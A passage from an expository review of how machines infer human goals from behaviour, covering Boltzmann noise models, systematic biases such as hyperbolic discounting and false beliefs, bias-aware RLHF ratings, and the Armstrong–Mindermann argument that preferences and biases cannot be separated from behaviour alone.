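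Bobu and colleagues reduce the weight of each path according to how many similar paths there are. If the three on the right count as identical, the weight of each is divided by 3, and the chance of going left returns to 0.5. In simulations with known rewards, this gave more accurate inferences than the standard model. But the modeller still has to decide what makes two paths similar. Three routes past different shops may need to count separately even if they are only a street apart.

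Applying the Boltzmann formula at each turn can also fix the example, because the person first chooses between left and right and only then among the paths on the right. Ziebart and colleagues treated this dependence on where paths fork as a fault. In their illustration, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first road. The turn-by-turn model gives these two routes a probability of 0.25 each and the third 0.5, and it predicts different probabilities for the return trip. If the two routes are almost the same, 0.25 each is sensible, but if they soon part and cross different districts, one third for each of the three routes may be better. Where two routes fork is therefore a poor guide to whether they are really different options.

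### One person's noise is not another's

Fitting a single β to people who differ in how carefully they choose can also produce a model that is wrong about all of them. Suppose two drivers follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 0.1, and an observer pools equal numbers of their trips on the three routes. The best single value is about 0.36, which predicts that a driver will take the 14-minute route 12 per cent of the time. The driver with β = 1 actually takes it 1 per cent of the time, and the other driver takes it 26 per cent of the time.

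The same person may also be more careful in some tasks than in others. Steering a robot arm through a difficult movement is harder than choosing the better of two recordings, so the demonstration will probably contain more noise. If the observer uses the same β for both, they treat an awkward jerk of the arm as strong evidence of what the person wants. In 2023 Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β with simulated and real people, and found that fitting it separately to each kind of feedback improved the learned rewards. Overestimating people's rationality could make the learned rewards much less accurate. When people acted very poorly, comparisons could be more informative than demonstrations, even if β was the same for both.

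Noise can also differ within a single demonstration. Someone may choose a good plan and carry it out clumsily, or smoothly carry out a bad one. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, give each kind of error its own β. Their model first chooses a strategy, such as placing a mug directly on a coaster or pulling the coaster closer first, and then chooses a particular movement:

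P(movement | strategy) ∝ exp(−β_execution × cost of the movement)

P(strategy) ∝ exp(−β_strategy × robust cost of the strategy)

The first formula also takes account of which movements the planner tends to propose, and excludes any that fail. The robust cost depends on all the ways in which a strategy could turn out:

robust cost = −(1/β_execution) × log of the average of exp(−β_execution × cost)

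where a failed attempt adds zero to the average. Suppose β_execution is 1. Four ways of placing the mug directly all succeed at a cost of 5. Of four ways of pulling the coaster first, one succeeds at a cost of 4 and three fail. The robust costs are 5 and about 5.4, so the direct strategy is better, although the other has the cheapest single movement. With β_strategy = 1, the person chooses the direct strategy 60 per cent of the time, and with β_strategy = 5, 87 per cent. The model thus assumes that people allow for their own clumsiness when they plan, as the participants in the pointing experiments did.

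Zandonati and colleagues use this model to teach a robot a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, uses the demonstrations to propose goals the person may have had, each written as a short computer program. For each proposed goal, a planner works out how someone pursuing it could have acted, then scores the proposal by how reasonable the demonstration would have been. For instance, a detour supports the idea that the person meant to visit a place on the way, but only if a more direct plan was available. The vision-language model then uses the scores to revise its proposals.

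The scoring also favours goals that explain otherwise surprising details. If a person keeps a mug upright all the way to the coaster, the goal "put the mug on the coaster" allows that movement but does not make it likely. "Keep the mug upright and put it on the coaster" fits better, because few of the movements that put the mug on the coaster would also happen to keep it upright.

In a two-dimensional simulation, after three demonstrations of tasks such as moving all the red objects to one corner, the system succeeded in 59 per cent of new scenes, compared with 22 per cent without the rationality scoring. On tasks that also involved counting or conditions, it succeeded in 24 per cent with the scoring and 14 per cent without it. Zandonati and colleagues then tested four long sorting and tidying tasks with a real robot arm. The system identified the goal in three of the four, with either one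 demonstration or three. Its plans achieved the person's goal in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three, compared with 10 per cent after three without the scoring. These percentages don't include errors in carrying out the plans, when the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects.

The large drop without the scoring shows that it helps to ask whether behaviour would have been reasonable under a proposed goal. It does not show that two values of β are better than one, because Zandonati and colleagues removed the whole scoring step rather than testing a single β. Four tasks is also a very small sample. Since both levels of the model treat errors as random, a demonstrator who makes the same poor choice every time will still appear to have a reason for it.

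## What happens when people's mistakes are systematic?

Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but an error that always goes in the same direction does not. Under a noise model such as the Boltzmann model, each repetition of the error looks like further evidence that the person wanted its result.

Impatience is a simple example. Suppose a person values a reward at its size divided by (1 + delay), where the delay is the number of steps until they reach it. A reward of 5 lies three steps along a road, a reward of 10 lies three steps beyond it, and the person can take only one. At the start, the larger reward is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and the smaller one 5/4 = 1.25, so the person sets out for the larger. Three steps later, the smaller reward is within reach and worth 5, while the larger is worth only 10/4 = 2.5, so the person takes the smaller one.

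Psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. Unlike a constant discount factor, it can produce preference reversals like those that Kirby and Herrnstein observed.

Suppose a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 ignores delay and considers two possibilities: the larger reward is worth 5 more to this person than the smaller one, or it is worth 5 less. The observer starts out 99 per cent sure of the first, which is correct. Under the first possibility, the person has a 0.7 per cent chance of taking the smaller reward, and under the second, a 99.3 per cent chance. When the person takes the smaller reward once, the observer's confidence in the first possibility drops to 40 per cent, and after a second time it falls below half of one per cent. Each further choice of the smaller reward makes the observer surer of the wrong answer. A lower β slows this down but does not stop it.

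The observer can still predict where the person will stop on this road. But the error matters if a machine uses the inferred reward to help the person, because the machine will bring them the smaller reward. It will also wrongly predict that someone making a binding choice in advance would pick the smaller one.

### Temptation and ignorance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes impatience and false beliefs in the human model. In its examples, a person looks for lunch on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, but divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are.

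Impatient people can differ in how they expect to behave later. A *naive* planner assumes that their later choices will follow their present preferences. This person takes the shortest route to the cafe and goes into a donut store on the way. A *sophisticated* planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

To work backwards from a path, the method scores many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, type of planner and amount of noise. Each score is the combination's prior probability multiplied by the probability that such a person would have taken the observed path. In the example of the two rewards, suppose the observer knows that the person set out for the larger reward, of unknown size L, and then settled for the 5. Setting out means that L/7 > 5/4, and giving in means that L/4 < 5, so L lies between 8.75 and 20. On the lunch map, the naive walker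 passes up a nearer branch of the donut store, which suggests that they were heading for the cafe. Evans and colleagues' model led to a similar conclusion, that either the walker's choices were very noisy or the walker liked the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

False beliefs add further explanations. The sophisticated walker's longer route also passes the noodle shop. If the shop is closed and the walker may not know it, perhaps they wanted noodles and went to the cafe only after finding the shop shut. The model allows for this explanation as well as the avoidance of temptation.

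Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew the map and had gone to the cafe on two earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one. In the second experiment, 71 people who weren't given this background wrote their own explanations. Their three most likely explanations of each path matched the model's, and in both cases false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above inconsistency over time.

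The third experiment showed 50 people a walker who chose the donut store on two trips out of three. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the people thought so too. A model that did not allow for impatience inferred that the walker preferred donuts.

The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The walker was also a drawing, so there were no real preferences to check the model's inferences against. The experiments therefore show that those inferences are much like people's, but not that they are correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

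### False beliefs about what actions do

A false belief about the dynamics can affect every action, whereas a false belief about one shop affects only a few choices. One of the people in the 10 cm push example wrongly believed that each push carries the hand 1.25 times as far as it does. An observer who knows that this person cares only about accuracy can work out the belief from a push of 8 cm, since 10/8 = 1.25. If the person then pushes 4 cm towards a target the observer cannot see, the target is probably 5 cm away.

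Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use these two stages in more complicated tasks. They first record people doing tasks with known rewards, and search for the believed dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable. The search uses the soft Bellman equation, but averages over the next states the person expects instead of those that would really follow. They then hold these beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks.

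One training task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs, because any behaviour in it makes sense if they believe that every button leads straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same button can't lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce, which helped in some cases.

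One experiment simulated users who misunderstood the controls for moving around a grid of 49 squares. For example, the "left" button might move them down. The method's estimates of what users believed about the controls became more accurate with more training tasks. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards from these users' demonstrations, but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs.

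Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds alone and 45 with the assistant. The method found that the players' actions would have been closer to optimal if the game had run more slowly. For each key press, the assistant calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the real action that came closest. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were significant. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

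This is good evidence that the estimated dynamics are useful, but it doesn't show that the players believed the game worked that way. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran at a lower speed. The assistant could help both kinds of player, while a lesson in the game's physics would help only the one with the false belief.

The method also depends on training tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues report that without them, learning the correct beliefs was usually too difficult.

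Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs in a different kind of data, where a person watches two short clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. A clip usually stops before the outcome is clear, so the choice depends partly on what the person thinks will happen next. They therefore score each clip as

score = total reward during the clip + V(final state)

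where V is the further reward that the person expects, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a robot is looking for treasure worth 10 points and loses 1 point per step. In clip A it moves one step left, to the edge of a grid. In clip B it moves two steps towards the treasure and has three to go. A person comparing the clips wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, where the treasure is. They expect a further 10 − 1 = 9 points after clip A and 10 − 3 = 7 after clip B. Including the steps already taken, the clips score −1 + 9 = 8 and −2 + 7 = 5, so they choose A. An observer who assumes that the person understands the grid has to conclude that the person likes the left edge. If the observer estimates V separately, the estimate of V can absorb the mistake, and the reward function can still be correct.

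Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. Some reward function must describe the person's goals, and the person's choices between clips must follow from one consistent picture of how the future unfolds, even if that picture is wrong. This approach does not require tasks with known rewards, but it does not cover someone like the impatient walker, whose ranking of the same two rewards changes on the way.

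### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

The impatient person's behaviour showed that the larger reward was worth between 8.75 and 20. A patient person's behaviour would have shown only that it was worth more than 5, since they would have walked on to it at any value above that. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied how often a bias is informative in this way, and what happens when the observer does not know about the bias.

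They represent biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which for rewards and uncertain outcomes reads:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

| Part of the calculation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with a Boltzmann-weighted average | Random error in choosing |
| Probabilities | Raise them to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
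| Probabilities | Multiply them by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
| Rewards | Compress large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion and insensitivity to size |
| Reward plus future value | Give more weight to the single best moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Discounting | Lower γ, plan only h steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Three forms of short-sightedness |

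For example, the driver from the previous section could choose a 12-minute tunnel, or a bridge that takes 10 minutes half the time and 20 minutes otherwise. An optimist with ω = 0.2 puts the chance of a clear bridge at 88 per cent instead of 50, expects the bridge to take 11.2 minutes, and so prefers it to the tunnel.

Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in their study because experimenters cannot give a real person a chosen bias. Experimenters also don't know a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked whether the inferred one was correct. In each simulation, the observer started with a set of possible reward functions and updated the probability of each after seeing a demonstration.

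The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, two actions per state and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the exact bias. With demonstrations of 30 steps, every bias except the change to the rewards, seven of the eight, had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Optimism revealed the most. Results were similar in a small grid world with icy squares, holes and two rewards.

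Behaviour is informative about a person's reward function only if they would have behaved differently under another one. In one layout of the grid world, a rational person always goes for the larger of the two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing, so their path shows its value.

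The same thing happened in a simulated car merging between two others, where the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. These tests measure information as the reduction in uncertainty about the reward, and identifying the weight with certainty would have scored log 4, or about 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the weight, so the observer gained only 0.004. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the observer gained 0.696, because those who cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road, which no one would want a car to copy.

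Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each bias with rational behaviour. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the results do not show that biases usually help. The benefit also depends on knowing the bias.

When the observer instead treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the inferences became far worse. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep the prior. This can happen because a wrong human model makes the observer confident in something false, as with the observer who began 99 per cent sure of the truth and ended less than 0.5 per cent sure of it. In the grid world, a short-sighted person may take the nearer reward without considering the further one, and a Boltzmann observer concludes from this that the further reward cannot be much better.

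A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst results. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or who confused planning a few steps ahead with heavy discounting, usually did better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice. These results make a strong case for modelling a bias known to be present. However, real people have several biases at once, including some nobody has yet described, and the simulations cannot show how well a rough model would work for such people.

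### Personal habits

A modeller can sometimes predict a repeated mistake without knowing its cause. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the person only wants to arrive quickly, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicts route B just as confidently on the fifth day as on the first, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones.

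Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws a policy once and keeps to it. The observer starts with the probability of each policy being drawn and updates these probabilities after each action. Suppose there are only two policies, "usually take A" and "usually take B", with starting probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and that a person following either one takes the usual route nine days out of ten. After four days on route A, the odds in favour of "usually take A" are more than 2,000 to 1, and the predicted chance of route A on the fifth day is about 90 per cent.

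Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that takes the current state and a long list of random numbers, and returns the probability of each action. Each list defines one policy. The training rewarded the network for policies that were successful and different from each other. They then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network on these games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

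They tested the predictions on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model had learned only from simulated games and had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person, but it did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens.

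Laidlaw and Dragan also used the models to train artificial partners, which they tested with a simulated player built from human recordings. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, partners with a memory of the player's earlier actions did about as well as those without one. Laidlaw and Dragan think this may be because partners with memory are difficult to train.

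The Overcooked result is some of the clearest evidence that real mistakes are not independent from one moment to the next. But the researchers knew what the players were trying to achieve. When the reward is unknown, a person who takes route A every day may be doing so out of habit or for a good reason, like the driver who passes the bakery. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to also improve reward inference, but leave that to future research.

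### Errors that change over time

A person's mistakes can also depend on the situation. Someone crossing a road may plan several seconds ahead when it is empty, but think only about the next step when a car approaches. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a model in which foresight varies in this way.

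Their method trains several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps, h, and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. A further network then looks at the current state and decides how much weight each policy gets:

P(a | s) = sum over h of [ P(h | s) × P_h(a | s) ]

where P_h is the policy with a foresight of h steps. The reward comes from adversarial training, in which one network learns to tell the participants' behaviour from the model's while the policies learn to make this harder.

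Kim and colleagues applied the method to two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot, and the model could look 2 to 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway, and the model could look 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's, on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
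|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The fairest test of varying foresight compares the two mixtures, because they use the same policies. In that comparison, varying foresight raised accuracy by 3.0 points in one task and 4.3 in the other. Plain imitation still predicted best, though a simple rule based on time to collision matched it on the highway. The new model's advantage is that it also estimates a reward function. However, its estimate was similar to the standard method's, with correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, so the more realistic planner has so far changed the predicted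 actions more than the inferred goals.

It is also unclear whether the model measures real foresight. People whose inferred depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, but this link was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for task score. Near vehicles, more impulsive people shifted their depth in opposite directions in the two tasks. The estimated shift in the highway task also varied considerably between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their foresight.

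Mistakes can also fade as people find out what they like. Someone new to a film service may watch several genres before settling on thrillers, and a system that assumes the early choices reflect settled tastes will misjudge what that person likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can learn about such a person from their choices alone. The study is purely mathematical, and its results differ for two kinds of learner.

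The first kind is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the total reward the best option would have earned minus the total the person earned. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find this person's favourite option by assuming it is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this guess has a total regret at most 1 higher than the person's. So the observer finds the favourite about as quickly as the person does.

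The observer may not learn anything more. A viewer who has watched only thrillers from the start has no regret if they love thrillers and dislike everything else, or if they like all genres equally. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases, so, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, any method's total error in estimating the rewards can keep growing in proportion to the number of choices.

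The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of each option's value that approach the true values. This person still chooses the worse options occasionally, so the observer can count how often the person has chosen each option and convert the shares into differences in value, as with the two driving routes chosen 73% and 27% of the time.

Suppose β = 1 and thrillers are really worth 1 more than comedies. If the viewer chooses the first 20 films at random and then knows their own taste, the expected shares give an estimate of 0.78 after 100 films and 0.98 after 1,000. The early choices stay in the record but matter less as it grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks at nearly the same rate, as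 long as no option becomes too rare. Most of the remaining error in the bound comes from the observer's limited sample rather than the person's early ignorance.

The second result requires the observer to know β, and both results require the person to learn successfully. The people who had to steady a shaking wrist do not fit this description well, because they kept using their most recent strategy even when another needed much less effort. Counting their choices for longer would not have corrected the error.

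### Biased ratings in the training of language models

Systematic mistakes also affect the ratings that developers use to train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually assume that raters follow the Boltzmann model, with the scores of the two answers as the values and the same β for every comparison.

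Raters can share a bias. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model trained on such answers would learn to give the wrong answer a high score.

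Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A separate language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ sets how much suspected bias is tolerable and k sets how sharply β falls beyond that point. If k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. While the two answers still have similar scores, the influence of each comparison on the reward model is proportional to its β. One sound comparison therefore outweighs three biased ones, by 0.98 to 0.06. A single β for all comparisons cannot do this, because it strengthens or weakens the biased majority and the sound minority together.

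The judge assesses the rater's choice rather than the question. A statistician who answers the Linda question correctly should therefore keep a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the ratings, marking the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. Before training on these ratings, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.8 per cent, with similar results for all the fixed values they tried. Training with the adjusted β instead raised the untrained model's score to 67.6 per cent. When five out of six ratings were biased, the adjusted method still reached 53.5 per cent. It also raised a second language model's score from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent. On a smaller set of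 questions, with only 21 used for testing, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85 per cent of the time, the gain in accuracy over a fixed β was more than 80 points. For the four kinds that it identified little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and then reversed those verdicts.

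Lowering β makes the reward model give less weight to a biased rating, whereas Chan and colleagues' observer, when it knows the bias, works out what the rating reveals. Giving the rating less weight loses little information on the Linda question, because people who commit the fallacy would probably give the same answer whatever they wanted from a language model. But if every rater committed the fallacy, no rating would favour the correct answer. The test questions also had correct answers, which many real comparisons do not. If a judge mistakes a rater's taste for a bias, it overrides what the rater wants, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism.

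## Can a person's biases and goals be learned together?

The methods described so far for handling systematic mistakes relied on outside help, such as a list of known biases, tasks with known rewards or a formula for how people choose. A machine that observes only behaviour cannot separate a person's goals from their flaws, however much it observes.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The *planner* p is whatever turns those wants into a policy π, including false beliefs, habits and limited foresight:

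p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so watching the person longer would add no information. The observer only has to split the policy into the right p and R.

A person's biases and goals cannot be learned together from behaviour alone. Let π be the person's observed policy, R any reward function, and p the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R combined with p fits the behaviour perfectly. This works for every R, so no behaviour can rule out any reward function.

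Suppose a person eats salad at lunch and crisps in the evening, and a machine that orders their food must infer what they want. There are two states, lunch and evening, and two actions in each. All five explanations in the table fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward at lunch (salad, crisps) | Reward in the evening (salad, crisps) | How the person chooses | Best order under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
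| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Salad, then crisps, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy maximiser | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the higher reward | Salad, then crisps |
| Greedy minimiser | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the lower reward | Crisps, then salad |
| Temptation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | The higher reward at lunch, the lower in the evening | Salad twice |
| Temptation reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | The lower reward at lunch, the higher in the evening | Crisps twice |

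Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations degenerate. Anyone can construct them from any policy, without knowing anything about food or people. The greedy maximiser, for instance, gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, like the cost function that made all behaviour optimal by construction. Many people would give the temptation explanation. The last row reverses every reward in that explanation and reverses how the person chooses, so the two changes cancel out.

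The five explanations always predict the same meals, but between them they recommend every possible order. In physics, a tie like this would hardly matter, because a physicist could use either theory and get the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay on the result, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. But a machine that acts on the wrong reward function will do the wrong thing, even if that function predicts the person perfectly. A comment on the essay gives a more disturbing example. If someone drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin, one explanation is that they would rather not need the coffee. Another is that they want heroin, which they would keep taking once they had tried it, and are making a mistake by not trying it.

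A cautious machine might look for a compromise that is never too bad. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how little this can achieve. Regret again means the shortfall from the best policy. If the machine cannot exclude any reward function, then for every policy π that it might follow,

largest regret of π over all R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all R

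For the reward function with the biggest gap between the best and worst policies, the machine's policy falls short of the best by some part of that gap. If every reward changes sign, the worst policy becomes the best, and the machine's same policy now falls short by the rest of the gap. One of these two shortfalls must be at least half the gap.

In the food example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret over the two meals is 4. A machine that orders salad twice could incur all of it, because the person might hate salad and love crisps. A machine that tosses a coin for each meal limits the expected regret to 2, exactly the half that the theorem allows, without learning anything about the person.

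These results show which cases an observer cannot rule out, but not how likely the bad ones are. Similar impossibility results exist throughout machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by assuming that simple explanations are more probable than complicated ones. A reviewer for the 2018 NIPS conference, where the paper appeared, pointed out that the regret theorem was not new and advised putting more weight on the argument about simplicity.

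### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue that the degenerate explanations are almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. A program for any pair of p and R that fits can be made to produce the policy by adding an instruction to apply p to R. A few more lines then produce any of the degenerate pairs from the policy. Suppose the shortest program for a pair that fits is 10,000 bits long and the additions take 100 bits. Each degenerate pair then needs at most 10,100 bits.

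Reversing an explanation also adds little to its length, because it takes only two minus signs. The temptation explanation and its opposite must then be similar in length, even though they lead to opposite recommendations about what the person should eat.

These results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is the single character "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. Switching between two languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proofs to "reasonable" languages, in which the additions and the minus signs are short. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but nobody has settled what makes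 a language reasonable in general.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a preference for simplicity picks the wrong answer also requires the sensible explanation to be longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments for this. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. A full description of this bias would have to account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation has to settle these disagreements, which takes information that the behaviour does not contain. Finally, philosophers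 and scientists have long looked for a simple account of human rationality without finding one.

This argument has a gap. These points show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for predicting a person might well work by representing what they want and how they fall short of it. If so, the sensible explanation could be the shortest of all, with the degenerate ones slightly longer. Even a slight difference can matter a great deal, because in the usual version of this prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable.

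The NIPS reviewer had a related worry that the draft assumed, without justification, that the sensible explanation contains a lot of information beyond the policy. The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing. The authors' best argument is probably that two people can agree about everything someone will eat and still disagree about whether the evening crisps are a mistake, and a program can predict the meals without including an answer to that question. This makes it unlikely that a preference for simplicity alone would find the right explanation, but it is not a proof.

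Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent planner's reward of zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy ones. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could still meet this requirement, because it spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

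### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observing the person cannot establish them. They compare this with David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. In the food example, "people usually choose what they want at lunch" is a normative assumption. It rules out the greedy minimiser and the reversed temptation, but does not determine whether the evening crisps are a mistake.

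People judge each other's biases and goals all the time, and they often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

Looking inside a person's head might help to separate their biases from their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose very strong hand could be beaten by only one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he holds that pair, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to charm him by losing and judge from his betting that he has the pair. Both explanations predict the call. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would have to trust that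 a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, so a scientist would need further assumptions to interpret what they found in Alice's.

Researchers do not yet know how many assumptions are needed. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. On the optimistic view, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would enable a machine to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information about what people want. On the pessimistic view, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. For instance, being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having an unusual taste. A machine that cannot already distinguish the two could treat every psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict, and learn nothing about which behaviour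 is mistaken.

Horter and colleagues used a language model trained on human writing as a judge, and it detected most of the biases they tested. This gives the optimistic view some support, but deciding whether eating the evening crisps is a mistake is harder than spotting a wrong answer.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, who has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considered even this version wide open.

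Christiano's argument depends on what the inferred goals are for. If a machine only has to match an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfect model of a doctor repeats the doctor's wrong diagnoses. To do better than the doctor, the machine needs a model of the doctor's mistakes, so that it can tell which behaviour to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy can't identify such a model, because a model that treats the wrong diagnoses as intended predicts them just as well. Christiano adds that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf.

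He accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving, where people act almost rationally. He doubts that these models would be adequate for designing a city or running a company. This doubt is a judgement about how hard the problem is, unlike the impossibility proof, and a good theory of human error could overturn it.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

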